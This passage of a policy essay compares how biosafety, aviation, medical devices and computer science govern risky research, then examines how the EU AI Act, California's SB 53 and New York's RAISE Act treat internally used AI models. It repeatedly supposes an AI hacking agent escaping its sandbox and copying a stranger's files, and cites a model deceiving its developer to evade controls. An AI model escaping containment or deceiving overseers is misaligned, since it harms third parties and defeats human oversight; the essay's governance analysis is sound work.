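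Most of the research accidents harmed or endangered only laboratory staff. Others went further:

- In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox. She worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory and had apparently never entered it. Investigators never established how the virus reached her.
- In 2004 two researchers caught SARS at a level 2 laboratory in Beijing. It spread to either six or eleven people in the community, depending on the source, and the mother of one researcher died.
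- In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus very probably leaked from ageing pipes at Pirbright in England. Farmers lost herds at four sites, and Britain faced limits on meat exports for months.

The largest event on the list is the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which infected millions. Manheim and Lewis are nearly certain that people introduced the virus. But it could have come from a laboratory escape, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release, so the epidemic should not be counted simply as a research accident.

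Some biosafety failures began when researchers misidentified what they were handling. In 2004, researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with what they believed were dead anthrax bacteria, and 49 of the mice quickly died. The bacteria were alive, though none of the researchers became infected. At Boston University, three people caught tularemia from what they thought was a harmless strain. Like a software level in aviation, a biosafety level offers the right protection only if someone has identified the hazard correctly.

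High containment does not remove the risk either. A researcher at a level 4 facility in Taipei caught SARS in 2003. In Australia, a worker who wore the proper equipment and apparently made no mistake caught dengue from a laboratory mosquito.

The 71 incidents cannot give an accident rate. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, and they describe the list as a lower bound. An earlier review of the medical literature had picked up only three of their cases. Many of the entries for 2003 to 2006 exist because an activist group, the Sunshine Project, requested university records for those years, so the cluster partly shows where someone looked. The authors also cite an anonymous survey in Belgium that uncovered between 74 and 95 laboratory infections over a period with only three public reports. (Their own table has slips too. It classes smallpox as bacterial.)

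Compulsory reporting produces a more complete record. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events in Canada from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. Canada alone therefore averaged about one confirmed exposure a week, while Manheim and Lewis's list has fewer than two incidents a year worldwide. The counts are not directly comparable because the Canadian system covers many milder organisms, but the gap suggests how much a voluntary record can miss.

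An accident that infects one person can lead to preventive treatment for many others. After a University of Chicago researcher died of plague in 2009, doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 30 other laboratory members, one household contact and 61 other close contacts, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. Two years later, someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax.

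### US policy on dangerous pathogen research

The most disputed experiments, often called gain-of-function research, deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn how a natural strain might evolve. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and introduced a special review in 2017. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

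On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and to suspend federally funded work of this kind elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order defines the research by its possible outcomes, such as resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts or the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Researchers and funders therefore have to predict what an experiment might produce before it starts, and reasonable biologists can disagree about that. An institution that breaks the rules could lose eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

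The White House science office had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. The order had tied the end of the suspension to the new policy, so the delay prolonged it. For research without federal funding, the order required only a strategy, including proposals for new laws where existing powers were insufficient.

### Where the rules begin

| Experiment | What triggers the rule | Who decides | What is required | Who can stop the work |
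|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flight | Flying an aircraft that lacks ordinary certification | FAA | A stated purpose and area, limits on where it flies, a warning to those on board | FAA |
| Significant-risk device study | Use on people, with potential for serious harm | Review board and FDA | Full application, consent, monitoring | Sponsor, review board or FDA |
| Lower-risk device study | Use on people, without that potential | Review board, though the FDA can overrule it | Consent, monitoring, records | Sponsor, review board or FDA |
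| Genetic engineering at an NIH-funded institution | Particular combinations of DNA and organism | Biosafety committee, plus NIH for a few experiments | Containment at a set level | The institution, or NIH through its funding |
| Work with a select agent | Possession | CDC or Department of Agriculture | Registration, security checks, inspections | The same agencies |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, under the May 2025 order | Federal funding and a dangerous possible outcome | Funding agency | Suspension until a new policy | Funding agency |

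One could conclude from these rules that early bench work is largely unregulated, and that regulation begins when an experiment could affect people who did not agree to it. This describes aviation well, since engineers can test what they like in a wind tunnel and the FAA's main concern with a test flight is the people on the ground.

Consent is only one of the conditions a medical device trial must meet, so the FDA can refuse a trial that volunteers would gladly join. The device rules apply from the first time a person is exposed to the device, willingly or not. Other rules protect animals. A federally funded laboratory that tests a pump in pigs needs approval from an animal-care committee, even though the FDA's trial rules exempt the test.

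Biology is the clearest exception to the idea that laboratory work is unregulated. Laboratories have legal duties for a select agent even while it is stored in a freezer, and many genetic experiments need a committee's approval before they begin. The reason is much the same as in aviation. A dangerous microbe can reach people outside the laboratory from the start, so a rule that applied only once there was a product or a trial would come too late to protect someone like Janet Parker. Biologists working with microbes that pose little danger have almost as much freedom as engineers using a wind tunnel.

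Regulators generally require approval at the point where an experiment could first seriously hurt someone other than the experimenter. That point comes earlier when what is being studied can escape. The United States doesn't apply this consistently, since a privately funded laboratory can do some genetic work without the approval a university would need.

The AI hacking agent would be more like a microbe than a pump, because it might escape its sandbox without anyone releasing it. Some proposals would give AI models hazard levels modelled on the biosafety levels. But laboratories know roughly how dangerous Ebola is from past outbreaks before they order a sample, while they may have to run the experiment to learn how dangerous a new AI model is.

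## How computer science governs its own research

Because most computer science experiments need no approval, the field relies on norms for how people publish results, compare them and correct mistakes.

### Fast publication, average scores and later correction

Researchers often post papers online as preprints before peer review. NeurIPS allows this so that authors can put a public date on their work and share it promptly. Under its 2026 rules, the conference also generally would not reject a submission because it compared badly with a paper that had appeared online only recently, after 1 March.

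NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to release the code for accepted papers. Ideally the code should run as submitted, and authors must explain if it does not, for example, because it needs special hardware. Other people can then rerun the experiment, but no one is required to, and reviewers may skip the supplementary material that contains the code. In contrast, an aircraft maker cannot finish level A software until someone other than the author has checked it.

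Researchers compare methods using benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with a common way of scoring. The main result is usually an average, such as the percentage of correct answers. An average works well for choosing between two methods, but it can hide the failures that matter most to a safety engineer. Suppose two programs each read 1,000 handwritten drug doses and get 990 right, so both score 99%. One makes ten small rounding errors, while the other misplaces the decimal point ten times, which could kill someone.

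Most benchmarks are also too small to reveal rare failures. A program that fails on 3 cases in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a 1,000-case test:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the same arithmetic, to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Researchers mostly correct mistakes after publication, by repeating experiments and publishing what they find. In machine learning, the main venue for this has been the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which NeurIPS (2026) made an official track of its 2026 conference. Entrants must first get their paper into a journal, so a flawed result may circulate for many months before a correction appears.

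These norms made sense when a failed experiment wasted little and harmed nobody. If a new sorting program crashed, its author lost an afternoon, fixed a line and ran it again. A committee that reviewed every run in advance would have wasted more time than the errors it prevented. Software also improves through repeated trials. Pete Warden, in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (2026), contrasts this with a skyscraper, whose design everyone agrees on before construction starts.

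Withdrawing a dataset or model works less well once other people have copies. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that some submissions to the conference used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers only by searching for the datasets' names late in the process. Model weights present the same difficulty, because a laboratory that takes down a file cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

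### The dispute over licensing software engineers

Some professions also control who may do the work. California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people, as Warden recounts. Seventy years later, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). The Texas licensing board asked two large professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it define an exam.

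When an ACM panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board said it wanted to assure public safety. The panel agreed that no existing form of licensing could do that. One reason, according to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, was that programmers had no equivalent of building codes. Some panel members still wanted to help Texas because they expected states to go ahead with licensing anyway. The majority worried that ACM's help would mislead people into thinking that experts knew how to make software safe.

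ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it premature and ineffective. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had become too closely associated with licensing, according to ACM (2002).

ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software. Its chairs were John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had earlier investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner. The other members included an expert in certifying aircraft software and a vice president of a company that made implantable medical devices. They unanimously opposed licensing software engineers under the existing system. Knight and Leveson explained why in 2002, in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*

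Many of their objections were practical. Every candidate for an engineering licence had to pass an eight-hour exam that covered subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying for it would leave students less time for computer science. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, while computing changed continually. After legal challenges over marking, they also used only multiple-choice questions, which Knight and Leveson considered unsuitable for testing skill in safety-critical software. A company selling software nationwide might need engineers licensed in every state. It was also unclear who on a large project would need a licence, since requirements writers, coders, testers and managers can all introduce a dangerous error.

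Knight and Leveson also doubted that licensing would protect the public. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies, and companies wrote almost all safety-critical software. The law would have covered an independent consultant but not a staff programmer at a firm that built radiation machines. Most licences carried only the title "Professional Engineer" and left holders to judge which kinds of engineering they were competent to do. The exam tested for minimal competence, and experts had not agreed on what a safety-critical programmer should know. An IEEE committee was compiling the essential knowledge for software engineering in general, but had explicitly excluded the special needs of safety-critical systems.

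Knight and Leveson's last worry was that licensing would expose software engineers to lawsuits. US courts had consistently rejected malpractice claims against them because theirs was not a licensed profession. Licensed engineers would probably need expensive insurance, and Knight and Leveson feared that courts and insurers would gradually come to define good engineering practice. An injured patient, however, might well see the right to sue as a reason for licensing.

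States could have fixed some of these problems by rewriting the exam or ending the exemption for company employees, but the lack of agreed knowledge was harder to fix. Knight and Leveson did not oppose regulation in general, and suggested alternatives including government oversight, standards and independent inspection of software products. Aviation takes a similar approach. DO-178C sets objectives for the software but does not require its programmers to hold a licence.

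Supporters of licensing went ahead with a national exam, which 12 people took in April 2013 and six passed. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that developed the exam, argued in *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM) that computing societies should help shape the rules instead of leaving them to lawyers and other engineers. He had written against licensing as recently as 2005, but a history of medical licensing, which had also begun with bitter disputes, helped change his mind. He reported that 40 states required licences for certain software engineers, but that only a very small percentage of the profession would need one.

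Only 81 people had taken the exam by early 2018, over five sittings, according to NCEES, the national body that ran it. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its board decided in February 2018 to drop this one, and NCEES gave it for the last time in April 2019.

In *Get Software Right*, Isaak compares this to giving up on licensing surgeons because too few of them took the test. But surgeons cannot operate without a licence, whereas most programmers could skip the exam and keep their jobs. The low numbers show that few people needed or wanted the licence, but they are weak evidence about whether licensed engineers would have written safer software. Licensing would probably have made little difference to researchers anyway, because the laws mainly covered people who offered engineering services to the public.

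### What review boards leave out

University review boards cover only research on people, so they would probably not see the hacking experiment. A board would review a study that paid 200 volunteers to talk to a persuasive chatbot, but it might never review the chatbot's training.

Even when a board does review a project, US rules direct it not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* points out. The board could protect the 200 volunteers but would not consider whether a government might later use the chatbot for propaganda.

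Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, conclude that most AI research falls outside review boards' remit. *Thorny Roses* (2023) similarly finds that in machine learning, boards typically review projects with human subjects or annotators (people who label data), but the wider effects of research are rarely reviewed. Exceptions include Microsoft Research, which has had a broader ethics programme since 2013, and projects with European Union funding, which undergo an ethics review.

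### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS tried to cover some of these wider effects by requiring every paper to include a statement of its positive and negative broader impacts. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, and ethics advisers examined the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The advisers received only 13 such papers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove a problematic dataset.

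For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted NeurIPS papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed if authors thought the requirement did not apply to them. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

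Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms, although some investigated the ethical issues thoroughly. Ashurst and colleagues saw an incentive to play down harms and little reward for thinking hard about them. The requirement was also in its first year, and authors had few examples to follow.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with its checklist in 2021. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the organisers had found that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss harm. Unlike the old statement, this discussion counted towards the paper's page limit. The organisers added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for the discussion, but authors could fill it with more results instead.

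In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions over ethical concerns. Bengio and colleagues describe the process as "educational, not prohibitive", and the outcomes fit that description. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which met the conditions. By 2023, the number of flagged papers had risen to 502, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023).

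Whether a paper got a flag depended heavily on who read it. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would produce less than one match, but a committee could still easily miss a paper with a real problem.

Ethics reviewers still only advise. NeurIPS (2026) said in its call for volunteers that the main programme committee alone decides which papers to accept, and that ethics review is not a disciplinary process.

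### Whether authors change flagged research

A rejected paper usually goes to another conference, where new reviewers may not know that anyone raised an ethical concern. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, a September 2026 paper by Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, studied what happens to the concern. It used data from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, because ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

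Researchers collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. They searched a public index of academic papers for later versions, using titles, authors and key terms, and checked the most promising matches by hand. This yielded 446 resubmissions. For each one, they compared the flagged part of the original with the same part of the new version.

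In 217 cases, there was no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, authors mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms or softening a claim. These two groups make up 83% of the sample. In the other 76 cases (17%), authors changed their methods, procedures or both. Some removed information that could identify people, obtained consent, added safety tests or restricted access to data.

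The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview. One said the changes to their paper were "mostly metric based", such as an extra table of results, and another compared peer review to a coin flip. Three people can't represent the whole field, but their comments fit the pattern in the papers.

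Some flags are mistakes, so the 83% figure does not mean that authors ignored a genuine danger in five papers out of six. When two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2021, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. Reviewers there also often asked only for a fuller discussion of the risks, so they may sometimes have wanted only a change of wording.

The sample also excludes papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to get in, and projects that authors abandoned. These are some of the cases where a flag might have had the most effect. But some of the 17% may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag. The study is good evidence that flagged research often reappears with its methods unchanged, but it cannot measure the overall effect of ethics review.

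Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can follow up. They also want an ethics review early in a project, while authors can still change their data and experiments.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University already reviews some projects this early. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) works with grant programmes, beginning with one at the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Researchers cannot receive the grant money until they complete the review. Bernstein and colleagues designed the ESR and tied it to funding because most AI projects never go before a review board but many researchers need a grant.

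Applicants must describe the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will design the research to address those risks. The designers added the second requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued that the risks were unlikely. HAI first selects the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a panel, drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology, then read each one and can ask for changes. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

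In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The teams' commitments varied in how much they changed the research. A team that planned to build AI tutors promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, but an oppressive employer could use the technology to monitor staff. The team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, which would affect the papers more than the technology.

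Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to repeat the review, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. The figure also relies on the researchers' own judgement, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The result is encouraging but not directly comparable with the 17% in the ICLR study, where outsiders looked for changes in the papers themselves.

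HAI still required the review in August 2026, when it invited applications for about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, according to its *2026 Seed Grants*. To get one of these grants for the hacking agent, a team would first have to discuss the agent's dangers. The panel might not include anyone who could judge whether the sandbox was secure, but it could ask the team to find someone who could. A company that funded the same experiment itself would not have to go through this review.

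### Computing's norms beside aviation and medical devices

Computer scientists consider harm and check one another's work, but usually later than aircraft and device makers do, and with less power to require changes. They also have no equivalent of aviation's anonymous system for reporting safety incidents, which NASA uses to look for dangerous patterns. Warden proposes a similar system for software.

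| Feature | Aircraft and medical devices | Computer science research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Engineers start before or during design | Authors usually discuss harms when they write the paper, though applicants for some Stanford grants do so before funding |
| Amount of evidence | Rises with the severity of the possible harm | Depends mainly on the scientific claim |
| Measure of success | Risk stays within limits chosen in advance | Often a better average score on a shared benchmark |
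| Independent verification | Someone other than the author checks the work, and regulators inspect or review it | Peer reviewers read the paper but need not examine the code, and replication is voluntary |
| After approval or publication | Makers must assess changes and report certain failures | Authors may correct or withdraw their work, and others may try to repeat it |
| Power to stop the work | Regulators can refuse approval, ground aircraft or order recalls | Conferences can refuse a paper and funders can refuse a grant, while review boards can stop studies of people |

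## What the law already requires of AI research, and where it stops

A company that pays for its own AI research doesn't need a grant or a conference's approval, so the law is the main outside limit on what it does. Most AI laws set duties for people who sell AI or offer it to the public, with lighter requirements for work done before that stage.

These laws are hardest to apply to a model that never leaves the company. Suppose a San Francisco firm with offices in Paris and New York trains a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and never releases it. Staff in all three offices use it to write code and plan experiments for its successor, and one team adapts a copy into the hacking agent. Real companies do something like this for months at a time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites an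 estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

### Training and testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they place AI on the European Union's market or put it into service there. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, to someone else or for the company's "own use in the Union".

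Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before either of these events, so the firm can do much of its training and testing outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The team could run the hacking agent against dummy machines under the exclusion, but a planned trial on a hospital's live network would fall outside it.

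Some duties may also begin during training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The San Francisco firm would pass it a tenth of the way through its training run. It is unclear whether the duty binds a firm with no plans to release the model. The Commission's staff had promised to explain how the rules apply during development, but *EU Commission* (2025), a review of the resulting guidelines by the law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation.

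### When internal use counts

Once the Paris staff begin to rely on the model, the company has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* calls this a reasonable reading, because the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between outside users and employees. The company may also be a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Even if only the San Francisco office ran the system, the Act could apply once the Paris office used the system's output, such as a new training method.

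Bringing the *system* under the Act might achieve little, though. The heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, which would not normally include helping researchers write code. The duties that matter here are to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. They apply to general-purpose *models* with systemic risk, and Article 2 mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market.

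According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools and access to the company's code to be much use to staff, so most internal deployment would qualify.

The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, then exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that sorts a company's invoices but not a frontier model.

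The firm could point out that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model, and that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Using a model to write code for the company's commercial chatbot might well meet that test, while using it to plan experiments for a model the company may never sell might not. The guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

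The wording seems to support coverage, mainly because the legislators singled out systemic-risk models. But the firm could weaken that case by keeping the model and all its output away from Paris.

### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI built specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that purpose alone. This exemption can continue once the system is in use, whereas Article 2(8) exempts only the work before that. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. The Act applies to product-oriented research once the resulting system is in service.

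*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. This distinction suggests two tests for AI research, one of scale and one of purpose. Small models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden objective, to study it would probably pass both. So would models trained to help researchers understand a network's inner workings. Work on using chips more efficiently would probably fail the test of purpose.

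Neither size nor purpose is a reliable test of whether work is scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and the EU's data-protection law also counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Purposes can overlap, because a study of a model's inner workings could lead to a discovery that shapes the company's next product.

If the team built the hacking agent only to measure what such agents can do, it would have a fair claim to the exemption. But the underlying model was made for many purposes, and legal scholars disagree about whether a special-purpose system built on a general model qualifies. The team would lose its claim if the security staff started using the agent to find flaws in the company's own software.

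The exemption's wording refers to the agent's purpose but not to how dangerous the agent is. In a biology laboratory, by contrast, the required containment depends on the organism. If a court borrowed the idea of "controlled conditions" from REACH, the company might have to show that its sandbox was secure before claiming the exemption.

### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life and to continue developing the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, much as a device maker does under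 ISO 14971.

The most informative document under the code is the model report, which includes evaluation results and describes how the company uses the model to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that signatories owe this report when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level. If internal use does count as placement on the market under recital 97, the company would owe the full report as well. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules.

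### How publishing a model can end the exemption

Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to share their code and models. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that doing so may bring research under the EU AI Act. Article 2(6) protects researchers who put a system into service among themselves or with a direct collaborator. It does not mention placing a system on the market, and uploading a model to a public website might count as placing it on the market even if nobody pays for it.

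One argument against applying the AI Act to a university that uploads a model is that the university is not engaged in a commercial activity. EU guidance on product law excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists, but non-profit bodies can still count as commercial, depending on how regularly they supply something and why. Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading because the Act expressly includes public bodies among the providers it regulates. Another argument is that the Act is a product-safety law and research outputs are not finished products. Wernick and Meding answer that it is hard to say when a system that keeps adapting is finished.

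Wernick and Meding's legal argument is plausible, but it probably affects fewer researchers than their title suggests. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A doctoral student who adjusts a public model and uploads it would therefore rarely owe the duties for general-purpose models. A student who posted a working demonstration of a hiring tool would have more to worry about, since hiring is a high-risk use. Wernick and Meding think enforcement against research organisations is unlikely, but they expect cautious university lawyers to discourage publication anyway.

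The San Francisco firm could hardly claim to be non-commercial. If it published the hacking agent's weights, it would lose the research exemption, and an open-source licence would not excuse it from the duties for systemic-risk models. Losing the exemption on publication gives companies a reason to keep research models private, which might be good for a hacking agent but would be a loss when other scientists want to examine a harmless model.

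The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, but a recital explains that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the research exemptions.

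### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the San Francisco firm would not have to publish a report on a model it used only internally.

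But a large enough firm must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

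Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework but can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. The fine makes this self-regulation closer to a binding rule. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead follows California's approach and relies on disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 the firm's New York office is still preparing for it.

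| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use risk summaries | Quarterly, confidential | Quarterly, confidential |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | None in the act |
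| Models covered | No equivalent geographic limit | Those developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The deadlines matter only if an event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An event also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the hacking agent escaped through a badly configured sandbox, copied files from a stranger's computer and hurt nobody, the company might not have to report it to California. Other laws on computer intrusion and data breaches could still apply.

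Two further California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026, concern outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to offer AI developers voluntary certification, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, but would not have required developers to hire them.

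### Federal action and the vetoed SB 1047

Federal action in 2026 has focused on the release of models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

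A model with no release date would never enter the 30-day window. Export controls could reach further, because US law can treat it as an export when a firm shares controlled technology with a foreign office or with a foreign employee inside the United States. The firm's Paris office would then concern US regulators as well as EU ones.

California came close to imposing duties on AI developers before they train a model. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. Both requirements would have applied to the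 San Francisco firm even though it had no customers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that size and cost were poor guides to danger, that smaller specialised models might be just as harmful, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but dropped the requirements that applied before training.

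### Three gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper studied the EU, California and New York laws and an unenacted federal bill, and found three weaknesses in how they handle internal use. The first is unclear scope. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". If one researcher tries the firm's model in March, 50 colleagues use it in April and the whole company depends on it by June, the laws don't settle when extensive use began. The EU law has a similar problem with the line between scientific and product-oriented research, which the July 2026 amendments did not change.

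The second gap comes from assessing a system only at one point in time, although it keeps changing. A company might evaluate a model in January, then train it on internal code and connect it to new tools in February. By March the model could be far more capable, yet the company might have judged each change too small to disclose. Staff can also make several copies of a model and adapt each one differently. The infusion-pump maker had to check a replacement keypad before using it, but under the state laws an AI company writes its own test for when a change is large enough to disclose. The EU code is somewhat better because it lists access to more tools or more computing power as a reason to update the model report, but the company still decides whether its earlier safety case has been materially undermined.

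The third gap, and probably the most serious, is that regulators lack information. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can examine a public model, but evidence about an internal one comes mainly from what the company chooses to share. Officials cannot demand documents about a model they do not know exists. New York's register will show which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run. Both states receive summaries that they cannot independently check against the underlying tests.

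New York's registration rule therefore partly closes the third gap. SB 813 and AB 1405 could make trustworthy outside checks easier to arrange, but under their 2025 terms a company could still refuse to let the checkers in.

Kwon and Casper acknowledge reasons for these gaps. Companies have real trade secrets, and a system that helps design its successor is both a working tool and a research project. A law could set duties according to what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it or it can access sensitive computers. That would target the risk well, but officials would often have to rely on the company's own account of what the system does. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

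## The view that researchers should bind themselves because safety is part of good research

Existing laws leave much of a company's internal research to its own judgement, and some researchers think the field should set most of its own rules. In their view, an AI system that harms people is badly made, so a competent researcher has a reason to prevent the harm even without a regulator.

### Russell's bridges

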